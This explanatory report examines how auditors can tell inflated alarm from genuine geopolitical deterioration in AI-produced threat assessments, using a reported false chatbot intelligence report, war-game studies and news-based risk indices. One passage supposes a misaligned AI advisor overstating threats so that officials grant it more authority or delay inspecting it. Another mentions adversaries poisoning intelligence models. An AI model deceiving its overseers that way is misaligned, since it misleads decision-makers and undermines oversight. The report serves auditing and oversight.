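# Telling manufactured alarm from real geopolitical deterioration in AI threat assessments

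## Why is rising alarm from an AI advisor hard to judge?

A threat assessment is a judgement about who might harm a state, whether they intend to, and whether they can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) breaks threat down in the same way. Analysts can establish a good deal about capabilities from satellite photographs. Intentions are much harder to judge, because they belong to a few foreign leaders who have reasons to hide them and who may not yet have made up their minds. Any judgement about the danger of war between two states is therefore partly inference.

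The people who use these assessments usually cannot check them. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service that can go where they cannot to observe for them and interpret what it finds. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile site, so they read a conclusion and decide how far to trust whoever wrote it.

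Governments have begun to delegate part of that work again, this time to AI systems. An AI advisor is an AI system whose assessments of foreign threats reach officials or leaders, directly or through analysts. When its assessments become more alarming, either the world has become more dangerous or the advisor has changed, and the assessments look the same to the official in both cases.

### AI in threat assessment by late 2026

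By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI system built by the CIA, according to Fortune (2024). Osiris writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions about it.

The CIA plans to use AI for much more than summaries. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers an April speech by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, flag trends and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, within a decade. Ellis also said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That will be hard to ensure if AI helps draft the key judgments, which are the conclusions at the start of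 an assessment and often the only part a busy reader takes in. He also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that AI produced the report with no human involvement, and that the coworkers will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Defense One's account does not say that humans were uninvolved in the report, and it is unclear how much a person checked it.

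The Pentagon's effort is larger and less specialised. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. The official also said that frontier models would spread from the controlled unclassified network to the secret and top-secret ones. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 million total. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now officially called, had counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the platform by June.

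None of these numbers measures how much AI is used for threat assessment, and most of the use is probably office work. But *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report about a Chinese ship that went from a chatbot to a commander. Hindustan Times' summary of that story, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, cites intelligence experts who said that parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common rule for verifying the output.

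Human analysts may sometimes do very little between the AI system and the policymaker. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, claims in a passage on imagery that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, though it gives no example. The piece also describes a hypothetical ambassador who asks an AI system for an updated threat assessment in the half hour before a meeting, and says that elements of this exist today. When reports are produced faster, there is also less time to check them. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave a domestic example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, where he described an agent for spot reports (short notices of an event) that cut a process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

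An auditor may not know which assessments to examine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warned that the output of generative AI can feed into broader assessments and then into nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. However, the general mood favours speed. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted CIA Director John Ratcliffe in the summer as saying that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach.

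### How alarm can rise while the world stays the same

Alarm here means the level of danger stated or implied in an assessment. Tension means the real danger of conflict between states, which nobody observes directly. Manufactured alarm is a rise in alarm that comes from the assessor rather than from the world, and it has at least five possible causes.

The most familiar cause of false alarm is plain factual error. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread online that flight-tracking data showed China sending cargo planes of military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim, and six repeated it as fact. In a threat assessment, that error would make two adversaries appear to be drawing closer. Errors can also make the world look safer than it is, but those don't produce warnings.

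Alarm can also come from the person asking. An official who asks for every sign that a country is preparing to attack will get a list of those signs, without the evidence against an attack. Users can also raise alarm more slowly, through training. Developers tune chat models partly on users' ratings, so if officials rate a vivid warning as more useful than a dull report of no change, later versions will tend to produce more warnings, even if no one intended that. Who owns the system may matter too. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, took a group of experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI assistant from the Defense Department might recommend different courses of action from one built elsewhere, since such systems tend to reflect their developers' biases. This is expert opinion from a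 workshop that did not measure the effect.

A change of model can also make an advisor sound more alarmed. GenAI.mil began with only Google's Gemini. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced at the end of August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. Two models given the same cables can describe the danger differently, so a series of monthly assessments that spans a switch may contain a jump that has nothing to do with the adversary. Of the five causes, this is probably the easiest to rule out, if someone recorded which model wrote each assessment.

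Outsiders may deliberately raise an AI advisor's alarm. According to Fortune, the risk that adversaries would poison intelligence models was already under discussion in 2024. Shanahan describes how an adversary could manipulate the indicators on which strategic warning depends, using deepfakes of leaders' statements or disinformation written by language models. A state that would benefit from a quarrel between two others has an obvious motive to do this. Manipulation can be hard to tell from error. The story of the Chinese cargo planes was manipulation if the first person to post it knew it was false and a mistake otherwise, but the chatbots' answers would read the same either way.

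The last possible cause is a misaligned system, one that training has left with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might overstate a threat because a crisis would serve those goals. A frightened government might, for example, give it more authority or put off inspecting it. This is a hypothesis about future systems, not a finding about Osiris or GenAI.mil. Whether AI systems will ever pose a threat of their own is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists describes three competing views of where the technology is going: that AI could become an autonomous power, that it is mostly hype, and that it is a powerful but normal technology. An auditor can look for the other four causes without settling that dispute, because none of them requires a system with hostile goals.

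### The baseline problem

The auditor's difficulty fits in one line:

alarm = tension + inflation + noise

Inflation is the part of the alarm that exceeds what the evidence about tension supports, whether by error or by design. Noise is anything that shifts the assessment without consistently pushing it in one direction, including chance variation in wording and genuine but misleading evidence. For example, an overestimate is noise if it comes from an adversary's bluff that any careful analyst would have believed, but inflation if it comes from a troop movement the advisor invented.

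The auditor sees only one of the four quantities, the alarm. If it rises by 30 points on a 100-point scale, tension may have risen by 30 while inflation stayed the same, inflation may have risen by 30 while the world stayed calm, or tension may have fallen by 10 while inflation rose by 40. All three histories produce the same assessments, so the auditor cannot tell them apart by reading the assessments.

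The auditor needs a baseline, a separate estimate of tension to compare with the alarm. The auditor builds it from one or more indicators, which are observable series or signs such as news counts, troop movements or market prices. The baseline will have errors of its own, but they must be independent of the inflation, so that whatever pushed the advisor's number up did not also push up the baseline.

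In an invented example, an advisor's alarm rises from 40 to 70 while an outside indicator on the same scale rises from 40 to 50. If the indicator is clean, 10 points of the advisor's rise are real and the other 20 are inflation.

That figure of 20 is less certain than it looks because it depends on four readings, two of the alarm and two of the indicator. If each reading has a typical error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the result has a typical error of 10 points (the square root of 4 × 25), so an estimate of 20 is only suggestive.

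The estimate of 20 can also be systematically wrong in two ways. It is too low if some of the inflation has also raised the indicator, and too high if the advisor has information that the indicator cannot capture. An advisor with access to intercepted communications may learn of preparations for war weeks before they show up in newspapers or prices, and during those weeks good intelligence produces the same gap between the two lines as inflation would. The calculation also assumes that the alarm does not affect tension, which stops being true once officials act on a warning and the other side reacts.

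### Putting two measures on one scale

The example assumed that the advisor and the indicator shared a scale, but in practice they never do. An advisor writes "likely" or gives a score out of 100, while a news index counts articles. To compare them, the auditor has to pick a reference period and match the two series within it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the reference year the advisor's alarm averaged 40 and typically moved by 5 points, while a news index averaged 120 and typically moved by 20. The auditor treats 120 on the index as equal to 40 on the alarm scale, and each unit of the index as a quarter of an alarm point, because 5 is a quarter of 20. When the index later reaches 160, the conversion gives 40 + (160 − 120) × 0.25 = 50, which is how the auditor gets a figure like the 50 in the example.

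Matching the index to the advisor's alarm in a reference year hides any inflation already present that year. Suppose true tension was 25 and the advisor was already running 15 points too high. The auditor, unaware of this, sets the index to 40. When the alarm later reaches 70 and the index reaches 50, the audit finds 20 points of inflation, though the real amount is 35. If true tension in the reference year was instead 60, the advisor was understating it by 20 points, and a later version that correctly reports 70 will look inflated by 20. The observed numbers are the same in both cases, so the comparison can measure how much inflation has changed since the reference year but not its total level.

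The size of the swings causes the same problem. If the advisor habitually overreacted in the reference year, so that half of each 5-point movement was exaggeration, a unit of the index is actually worth an eighth of a point. The rise from 120 to 160 then represents 5 points of tension, and the inflation since the reference year is 25 points.

An earlier reference period, from before analysts took up AI, would not fully solve this. It would have to end before the spring of 2024, when thousands of analysts were already using Osiris, and the auditor would then be matching the index to assessments by human analysts, who have leanings of their own.

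### Two errors of the advisor's auditor

An audit of an AI advisor can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful discount means judging a warranted warning to be inflated, as happens to the formerly complacent advisor above. Missed inflation means accepting manufactured alarm as warranted, for instance because the indicator reflects the same false story as the advisor's warning. Intelligence scholars usually discuss other errors, which are mismatches between a warning and actual events and don't involve an audit.

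| Error | Where it occurs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The warning | Someone warns of deterioration when none has occurred |
| Missed warning | The warning | Deterioration is real, and decision-makers get no effective warning of it |
| Wrongful discount | The audit | The auditor calls a warranted warning inflated |
| Missed inflation | The audit | The auditor passes manufactured alarm as warranted |

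The second pair differs from the first because whether a warning is accurate and whether the advisor inflated it are separate questions. If a state masses troops on a border for an exercise and conceals the purpose, a warning of attack is a false alarm. The evidence still supports the warning, so an auditor who passes it makes no mistake. If an advisor instead fabricates a missile deployment in the same month that relations collapse over something else, its warning is not a false alarm, because deterioration has occurred. But an auditor who passes it has missed the inflation, and the advisor will go on fabricating.

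The consequences differ as well. If the auditor wrongly discounts a real warning, officials miss it only if they believe the auditor and no other warning reaches them. A correct finding of inflation can also do damage if the auditor reports it in a single word. In the invented example, the advisor overstated the danger by 20 points, but the danger also grew by 10. Officials who hear only that the alarm was "inflated" are likely to dismiss the real increase along with the exaggeration.

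## Do AI systems overstate international threats?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US military intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was wrong, and an analyst had used a chatbot to produce it. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September, relying on unnamed sources. Many other outlets have since repeated it, but nearly all rely on CNN's reporting, so they add little evidence.

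### From a cargo manifest to an interception

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may not matter much, since a former senior official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

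The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. This step may have done as much harm as the first. It added no evidence, but it produced the kind of document commanders are used to trusting. Officials seem to have learned of the chatbot's role only when they went back to check, which suggests that the report did not disclose it.

Four sources told CNN that by then armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake. They called off the operation, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

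This account has some large gaps. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has said which checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the interception, or whether the analyst noticed the chatbot's error. CNN never found out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders have only a source's word that the report was "entirely false". Retellings differ on whether the same source said it "almost started a war". Ynetnews and AFP attribute both remarks to one person, while TechRadar attributes them to two.

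Some of the retellings also made the story more alarming, which shows that people can inflate a threat without a chatbot's help. TechRadar's headline referred to nuclear arms on board, whereas CNN's sources spoke of components. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changed "a war" to World War III.

The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the incident. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, and that it is committed to rigorously verifying all intelligence inputs.

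Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports on a letter from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. The senators want inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access, and they want more of the findings made public. Their letter does not independently confirm the incident, because it relies on public reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination. It also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. That would also be a serious failure, but using outdated map data is a different problem from overstating a threat.

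The senators want standards strict enough to keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence product. No agency could promise that, just as none could promise to circulate no human errors. A narrower rule requiring someone to check the underlying intelligence before forces move would have stopped this report earlier. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who similarly warned of the risks when speed takes precedence over verification.

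### What the ship case can tell an auditor

Officials found the error by checking the source. A baseline would probably not have helped them, because the United States was at war in the region. An index of Middle Eastern tension would have been high, so a report of nuclear components at sea would have seemed plausible. An index showing calm US-Chinese relations might have prompted somebody to question the report, but it could not have shown what the ship was carrying.

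Checking the source works well when a warning rests on one traceable fact. It works much less well for a judgement such as "the risk of war has risen from low to moderate", which an AI advisor might base on thousands of documents. Even if every document is accurate, the advisor could overestimate the risk by giving too much weight to the frightening ones. Auditors need a baseline mainly for judgements like this.

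The case is also weak evidence on whether AI systems lean towards alarm. Suppose a chatbot misreads 20 of every 1,000 cargo manifests, making 10 harmless cargoes look dangerous and 10 dangerous ones look harmless. A false alarm can lead to aircraft being launched, and then someone checks. When a dangerous cargo looks harmless, the ship sails on and nobody has a reason to check. Journalists would hear only about the false alarms, even though the chatbot made both errors equally often.

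To find out whether an AI system tends to overstate or understate threats, researchers have to give it many cases and count its errors in each direction. Most experiments on AI and international crises measure something else.

### What simulated crises measure

Rivera and colleagues began this line of work with a war-game study in 2024. Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games followed in February 2026, then a game about Greenland in May and the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark in August. In a typical game, a language model plays a national leader, reads a description of a crisis and chooses what to do next.

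In the result that attracted the most attention, chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) mentions this finding from a King's College London preprint, almost certainly Payne's.

However, that result may not hold under other instructions. A 2025 study examined ways to manage escalation in off-the-shelf models, which are used much as the developer supplies them. If users can reduce escalation, the escalation rate depends on the instructions as well as the model, and an agency's own set-up could behave quite differently from the one tested.

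Even a reliable escalation rate would not settle whether a model overstates threats, because a decision to escalate depends on two things: how likely the model takes an attack to be, and how it weighs the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the adversary will attack, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of striking first. If a first strike would certainly prevent the attack, a leader who simply minimises expected losses strikes when

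*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

In an invented example, two models both assign a loss of 100 to being attacked. Model A estimates a 10 percent chance of attack and assigns a harm of 5 to striking first. Its threshold for striking is therefore 5 percent, so it strikes. Model B estimates a 50 percent chance of attack but assigns a harm of 60 to striking first, which raises its threshold to 60 percent, so it waits. A study that counted only strikes would rate B the safer model, even though an AI advisor built on B would send officials much more frightening assessments.

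It would also be a mistake to infer from a model's aggressive play that it overestimates the threat from its opponent. A model that threatens nuclear use in every game may have a realistic view of its opponent but see little risk in making threats. That would be a good reason to keep it away from decisions about nuclear weapons.

### Predicting the opponent

In Payne's 2026 games, the models predicted their opponents' moves badly. This bears more directly on threat assessment than the moves the models chose, because predicting an opponent is closer to an advisor's job. Predictions are also easier to check in a game than in real life, because the opponent's next move is recorded.

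Bad prediction is still not the same as overstatement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an opponent makes four moves which rate 20, 40, 30 and 50 on a 100-point scale of aggression:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Average size of error | Average error with its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's actual move | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 | | |
| First model's prediction | 35 | 55 | 45 | 65 | 15 | +15 |
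| Second model's prediction | 35 | 25 | 45 | 35 | 15 | 0 |

The two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first consistently overstates the threat. The second model's errors are noise and cancel out. An auditor using a prediction score from a crisis game should therefore ask for the signed errors, since accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

Another difficulty is that the opponents in these games are also language models. If chatbots almost always threaten nuclear use, a chatbot that expects nuclear threats from its opponent is right, and its signed error within the game will be close to zero. But real governments get through most disputes without making nuclear threats, so the same expectation would greatly overstate the threat they pose and could make the model a poor advisor.

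The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark examines how far a model's decisions depend on which state is acting and how the threat is framed. Framing matters to an auditor because it can raise alarm when nothing in the world has changed. If a model chooses war after one description and talks after another with identical facts, the wording caused the difference. But the comparison cannot show which decision the facts better supported. Sensitivity to the acting state is even harder to interpret, because it could be prejudice picked up in training or a fair reflection of states' different doctrines and weapons. Like the games, the benchmark measures decisions, so it does not separate what a model believes about a threat from how it weighs the consequences of each choice.

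### Forecasts of a real war

Forecasting questions avoid that problem because they are about what will happen, not what the model would do. In a 2026 study, models answered such questions while a war was still unfolding, and they did better on its economic consequences than on the strategic intent of the states involved.

That pattern is unsurprising, because past wars and embargoes left plenty of data on what happens to prices and shipping, while intentions are hard to judge even for human analysts. It is awkward for anyone using an AI advisor, because a threat assessment depends largely on intent. An official who has seen a system predict oil prices well may reasonably start to trust it, and then also trust its judgments of intent, where it is weakest.

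A weaker record on intent could mean that models overestimate hostility, underestimate it, or guess. Forecasts made during a war are also of little use for detecting false alarms of war, because the war has already begun. The most important test for manufactured alarm would cover long periods of peace, when an advisor that overstates threats would keep predicting attacks that never come.

In one well-known claim of success, a contractor called Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 percent certainty four months in advance, according to Fortune. The forecast was for an unnamed US government client. If this is accurate, the system gave officials useful warning. But outsiders can't tell how many other forecasts the system made at 80 percent or how many of those came true. This one forecast therefore can't show whether the system overstates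 threats, because a system that gave every tense border an 80 percent chance of invasion would also have been right about Ukraine.

### The missing record

No published study appears to score an AI advisor's threat estimates over time against what later happened. Agencies may keep such records in secret. The public experiments each test particular models at one moment, so none of them can show that a system has become more alarmist.

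A good record would be slow to build, partly because chance can hide even a twofold overstatement in a small number of forecasts. Suppose an advisor gives each of 20 pairs of states a 20 percent chance of a military clash within the year, when the real chance is 10 percent. Its estimates imply 4 clashes, and on average there will be 2. But even if the advisor were right, the number of clashes would typically vary by about 1.8 from chance alone (the square root of 20 × 0.2 × 0.8), so 2 clashes would not be unusual.

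After 200 forecasts, the estimates imply 40 clashes, with a typical variation of about 5.7, but on average only 20 will occur. Chance would be a poor explanation for a gap that large. This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, but they would not be, because one regional war can produce several clashes at once. The number of forecasts needed in practice is therefore higher.

An AI advisor may change before it has made enough forecasts for this test. GenAI.mil went from offering one company's models to offering models from three companies in about nine months. An auditor who pools forecasts across such a change mixes advisors that may err in different ways, but one who starts again with each new model loses the forecasts already collected. To show that threat inflation had grown, the auditor would need two records of this length, an earlier one and a later one.

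Agencies could get results sooner by scoring forecasts of smaller events, such as missile tests and border incidents, which happen often enough to give a usable sample within months. But an advisor might be well calibrated on missile tests, where feedback is frequent, and still exaggerate the chance of a war, where there is hardly any.

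## What do news indices and event datasets measure?

An auditor who has no record of an advisor's past forecasts can look for a baseline in the news. Economists count newspaper articles about international danger and publish the result as a monthly index. Political scientists turn individual reports into databases of what states did to one another. Many of these series are free to download, and some start decades before the first AI advisor. They measure tension only indirectly, because newspapers report events and people's fears.

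### How Caldara and Iacoviello count articles

Two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board designed the best-known of these series, the Geopolitical Risk index, to cover wars, terrorism and tensions between states (Caldara and Iacoviello, *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, 2022). The European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank follow the index.

Caldara and Iacoviello start with the electronic archives of ten newspapers, six American, three British and one Canadian, which together publish about 30,000 articles a month. They search for articles in which two kinds of word occur together, such as "war" or "conflict" within two words of "fear", "risk" or "warn". They exclude articles containing words such as "movie", "anniversary" or "sport", because these often use the language of war about something else. They then divide the number of matching articles each month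 by the total number of articles, and scale the result so that the average for 1985 to 2019 is 100. With invented numbers, if 900 of 30,000 articles match in a month, the share is 3 percent. If the average share for 1985 to 2019 is 2 percent, the index for that month is 150.

Five of the query's eight categories make up a separate index of threats: threats of war, threats to peace, military build-ups, nuclear threats, and terrorist threats. The other three make up an index of acts: the beginning of a war, its escalation, and terrorist attacks.

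The threat categories also capture some acts. The build-up category, for example, includes "blockade", "sanction" and "embargo", which are things states do to each other. The build-up and nuclear categories also have a looser matching rule than the rest, because the two words can appear anywhere in the same article. A story about an oil company that mentions sanctions in one paragraph and the military in another would count. Since 1960, these two categories have supplied about 42 percent of all matches and about 71 percent of threat matches.

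A historical version of the index uses three American newspapers and goes back to 1900. Separate indices for 44 countries count articles that match the query and name the country or its main city. An article about the war with Iran that mentions Beijing once would therefore raise the index for China, even if it contained nothing about Chinese conduct.

Caldara and Iacoviello still maintain the index, and they updated the monthly data on 2 November 2026. The latest values are always preliminary because some newspapers reach the database late. An auditor who compares this month's alarm with this month's index should save the version used and repeat the comparison once the figure stops changing. The search terms have not changed since 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots did not influence them. Chatbots may, however, have written some of the text now being searched.

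### Do the counts match what people read?

Caldara and Iacoviello (2021, *Online Appendix*) built a human version of the index to check the automated count. People read 7,365 articles, drawn at random from those containing words such as "war" or "military", and decided whether each one concerned rising tension. The two versions had an annual correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

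They and a team of research assistants also scored 44,000 front pages of the New York Times from 1900 to 2019. A day scored 5 if a banner headline was about geopolitical tension, 2 if the lead headline was, 1 if only a lesser headline was, and 0 otherwise. This measure uses no fixed list of words, so changes in journalists' vocabulary should not distort it. Its correlation with the automated index was 0.86.

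A further check for false positives covered 2,400 articles that the query had selected. Of these, 79 percent discussed high or rising tension. Most of the others were about something else, such as memories of past wars, and fewer than 1 percent reported that tension was low or falling. The query therefore rarely confused fading fears with growing ones, which a search for "war" near "fear" could easily have done.

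It is less certain how many relevant articles the query misses. The human version of the index drew only on articles containing at least one of four terms (geopolitics, war, military and terrorism), so a relevant article without any of them could not affect the 0.93. Caldara and Iacoviello also read 585 articles without those terms and found that 2.6 percent mentioned high geopolitical risk. The three newspapers in the historical index publish about 10,000 articles a month. About 1,600 contain at least one of the four terms, and a third of those, or roughly 530, concern rising tension. Applying the 2.6 percent to the other 8,400 gives about 220 more, so nearly 30 percent of the relevant articles may contain none of the four terms. This estimate is rough because it depends on about 15 articles in the sample, and the full query will catch some of the 220 because it has many more words.

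In *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, Carlson and Dell (2025) warn that researchers who check only documents containing selected keywords, a common practice, cannot learn how their method errs on the rest. Carlson and Dell recommend giving every document some chance of being checked, with a higher chance for kinds that are rare or especially informative.

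A steady error rate would matter little to an auditor, because the index compares each month with its own average, but a changing rate could mislead them. The query has no term for cyberattacks, sabotage or drones, so an article about a cyberattack counts only if it contains some other matching pair of words. If two rivals came to rely more on such methods, the index could stay flat while their relations got worse.

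### Attention and danger

The human index and the front-page scores are both based on newspapers. They show that the query counts roughly what a careful reader would count, which is attention to danger. Danger itself, the chance that something terrible will happen, can rise without anybody writing about it.

Caldara and Iacoviello offer some evidence that news coverage follows events. Reporting on murders, hijackings and nuclear tests rises and falls with how often they occur, and the historical index has a correlation of 0.82 with worldwide deaths from armed conflict. But deaths measure what has already happened, so the acts index unsurprisingly follows them much more closely (0.83) than the threats index does (0.46). The two world wars also account for much of the relationship, which weakens after the 1950s.

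Over long periods, the level of the index is hard to interpret. It has been higher in almost every year since the Second World War than in any year between the wars. If it measured only danger, most of the 1990s would have been more dangerous than 1938. Caldara and Iacoviello suggest that two world wars left people more attentive to the risk of another. Nuclear weapons may also have made the later period more dangerous, but the index cannot separate the two explanations. Caldara and Iacoviello say its jump to a higher level after September 2001 could likewise reflect greater risk or greater public fear of it.

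The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 was probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, but it is only the eighth-largest monthly shock to the index since 1900, about half the size of the one in September 2001. Caldara and Iacoviello point out that the crisis was far more dangerous than people understood at the time. Newspapers could not report what governments kept secret or did not know themselves. The index may also miss changes that take years, such as the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, because no single month looks remarkable. This is a serious weakness for detecting a slow deterioration in relations between two powers.

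Ortiz, Rodrigo and Saborido (2026), in *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk*, argue that an index made from English-language newspapers measures when a country attracts international media attention, not how people there perceive the risk. They built daily indicators for 42 economies from local-language media. For geopolitical risk, they multiply the amount of coverage by its tone, which software scores from −10 to +10 using lists of emotional words. Local sources add local knowledge, but weighting by tone adds a new source of error. If coverage stays constant and the average tone worsens from −2 to −4, the indicator doubles even if no additional events occur. A government that controls the press can also change the indicator by setting the tone of coverage.

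An index built from faster sources can depend even more on what its compiler chooses to include. In *CausalAlpha*, Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta (2026) built a daily index from six channels on Telegram, a messaging app where reports from a war zone often appear before newspapers print them. Words about conflict appeared in 64.3 percent of the messages. Two of the six channels report mainly on the war in Ukraine, and Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta acknowledge that this focus limits what the index can show about geopolitical risk in general. Choosing six other channels would have changed the level of danger the index showed for the same days.

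### From a news report to a scored event

Event datasets try to record what actors do rather than the words that news reports use. For example, news outlets reported in 2022 that President Biden had publicly called President Putin a war criminal. A human or automated coder reduces that report to a date, an actor (the United States), a target (Russia) and an action. The coder then gives the action a code from a standard list, usually CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which sorts actions into cooperation or conflict and into words or deeds.

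The dataset then scores how friendly or hostile the action was. Most datasets use a scale published by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein in 1992, which runs from −10 for the most hostile actions to +10 for the most cooperative. Datasets that apply it mechanically give every event of one type the same score, so a clash that kills one soldier scores the same as one that kills fifty.

Fan (2026), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to search for events and to adjust each score to the event's context and severity. The resulting database has 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024, each involving at least one of 24 major nations. For the United States and Russia in 2022, the model recorded six:

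| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| US military aid to Ukraine | −8.0 |
| Sanctions on Russia | −7.5 |
| US campaign to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council | −6.5 |
| Biden calls Putin a war criminal | −5.5 |
| US-led condemnation in the UN General Assembly | −4.5 |
| Exchange of the prisoners Brittney Griner and Viktor Bout | +7.0 |

The scores add up to −25, so the average for the year is about −4.2. Without the prisoner exchange of a basketball player for an arms dealer, it would have been −6.4. The exchange makes the average about a third less hostile, though few people would say it reduced the hostility between Washington and Moscow that year by that much. The invasion of Ukraine is not on the list because it was not directed at the United States.

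Fan then blends each year's events with those of earlier years, whose weight shrinks by 30 percent a year. This suits research on economic growth, where the effects of better relations build up over decades, but it would delay an auditor trying to detect deterioration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair of states enters a year with a friendly score of +3 that carries the weight of 10 events. Those past events now count as 7. If the new year brings 6 events averaging −4.2, the blended score is (7 × 3 − 6 × 4.2) / 13, or about −0.3, which is close to neutral even though the relationship has collapsed.

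### How one incident becomes ten

An auditor would probably want a monthly score without blending. In a hypothetical month, two neighbouring states have four dealings with each other. The auditor averages their Goldstein scores and reverses the sign, so a higher number means more hostility.

| Incident | Goldstein score | Records, one per incident | Records, with repeated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
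| Fisheries agreement | +6 | 1 | 1 |
| Phone call between ministers | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal protest | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning shots at a patrol boat | −8 | 1 | 10 |
| **Hostility score** | | **0.5** | **5.7** |

When the dataset contains each incident once, the month looks almost neutral. But newspapers will write far more about the warning shots than about the fisheries agreement. If the dataset counts ten reports of the shots as ten separate events, measured hostility rises to 5.7 even though nothing more has happened at sea.

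Software can merge records that share the same actors, action and date. It will miss some duplicates, because one newspaper dates the shots to Tuesday and another to Wednesday, or one reports a clash and another an attack. An article looking back on the incident a week later may be counted as a new event. Adding the scores up instead of averaging them distorts the result further, since total hostility would then go from 2 to 74.

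Many routine reports can also hide a crisis. If the month had included 200 reports of meetings and trade deals, each scoring +2, even ten records of the warning shots would hardly have moved the average. Large automated datasets often have this problem.

### Comparing the datasets

Three widely used datasets are built by software that extracts events from the news. GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) monitors media in more than 100 languages and updates throughout the day. ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) began as a US military research project and has since been replaced by POLECAT, which is also automated but uses a newer coding scheme. The Cline Center's Historical Phoenix data covers a longer period from fewer sources.

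Fan compared these three with the new database for 1995 to 2018, using developments that other researchers had already documented, such as military disputes, sanctions, alliances and embassy openings. For each development, Fan checked whether each dataset contained a matching event and how far the pair's average score for the year moved from its usual level.

| | Fan | ICEWS | GDELT | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
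| Average number of events in a year with a documented development | 3 | 372 | 4,083 | 61 |
| Developments matched by an event in the expected direction | 92% | 87% | 97% | 79% |
| Change in average score, years of documented conflict | −1.47 | −0.48 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Change in average score, years of documented cooperation | +0.48 | +0.19 | +0.03 | −0.13 |

GDELT has the best matching rate, but that means little because at least one of 4,000 events will nearly always be hostile. GDELT's average score falls by only 0.12 on a 20-point scale in years when states fought, threatened force, imposed sanctions or broke off relations. Phoenix moves in the wrong direction in years of cooperation, although that result could be due to chance. An auditor who used GDELT's plain average as a baseline would see almost no change in tension during a real confrontation, and might conclude that an advisor's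 justified alarm was inflated.

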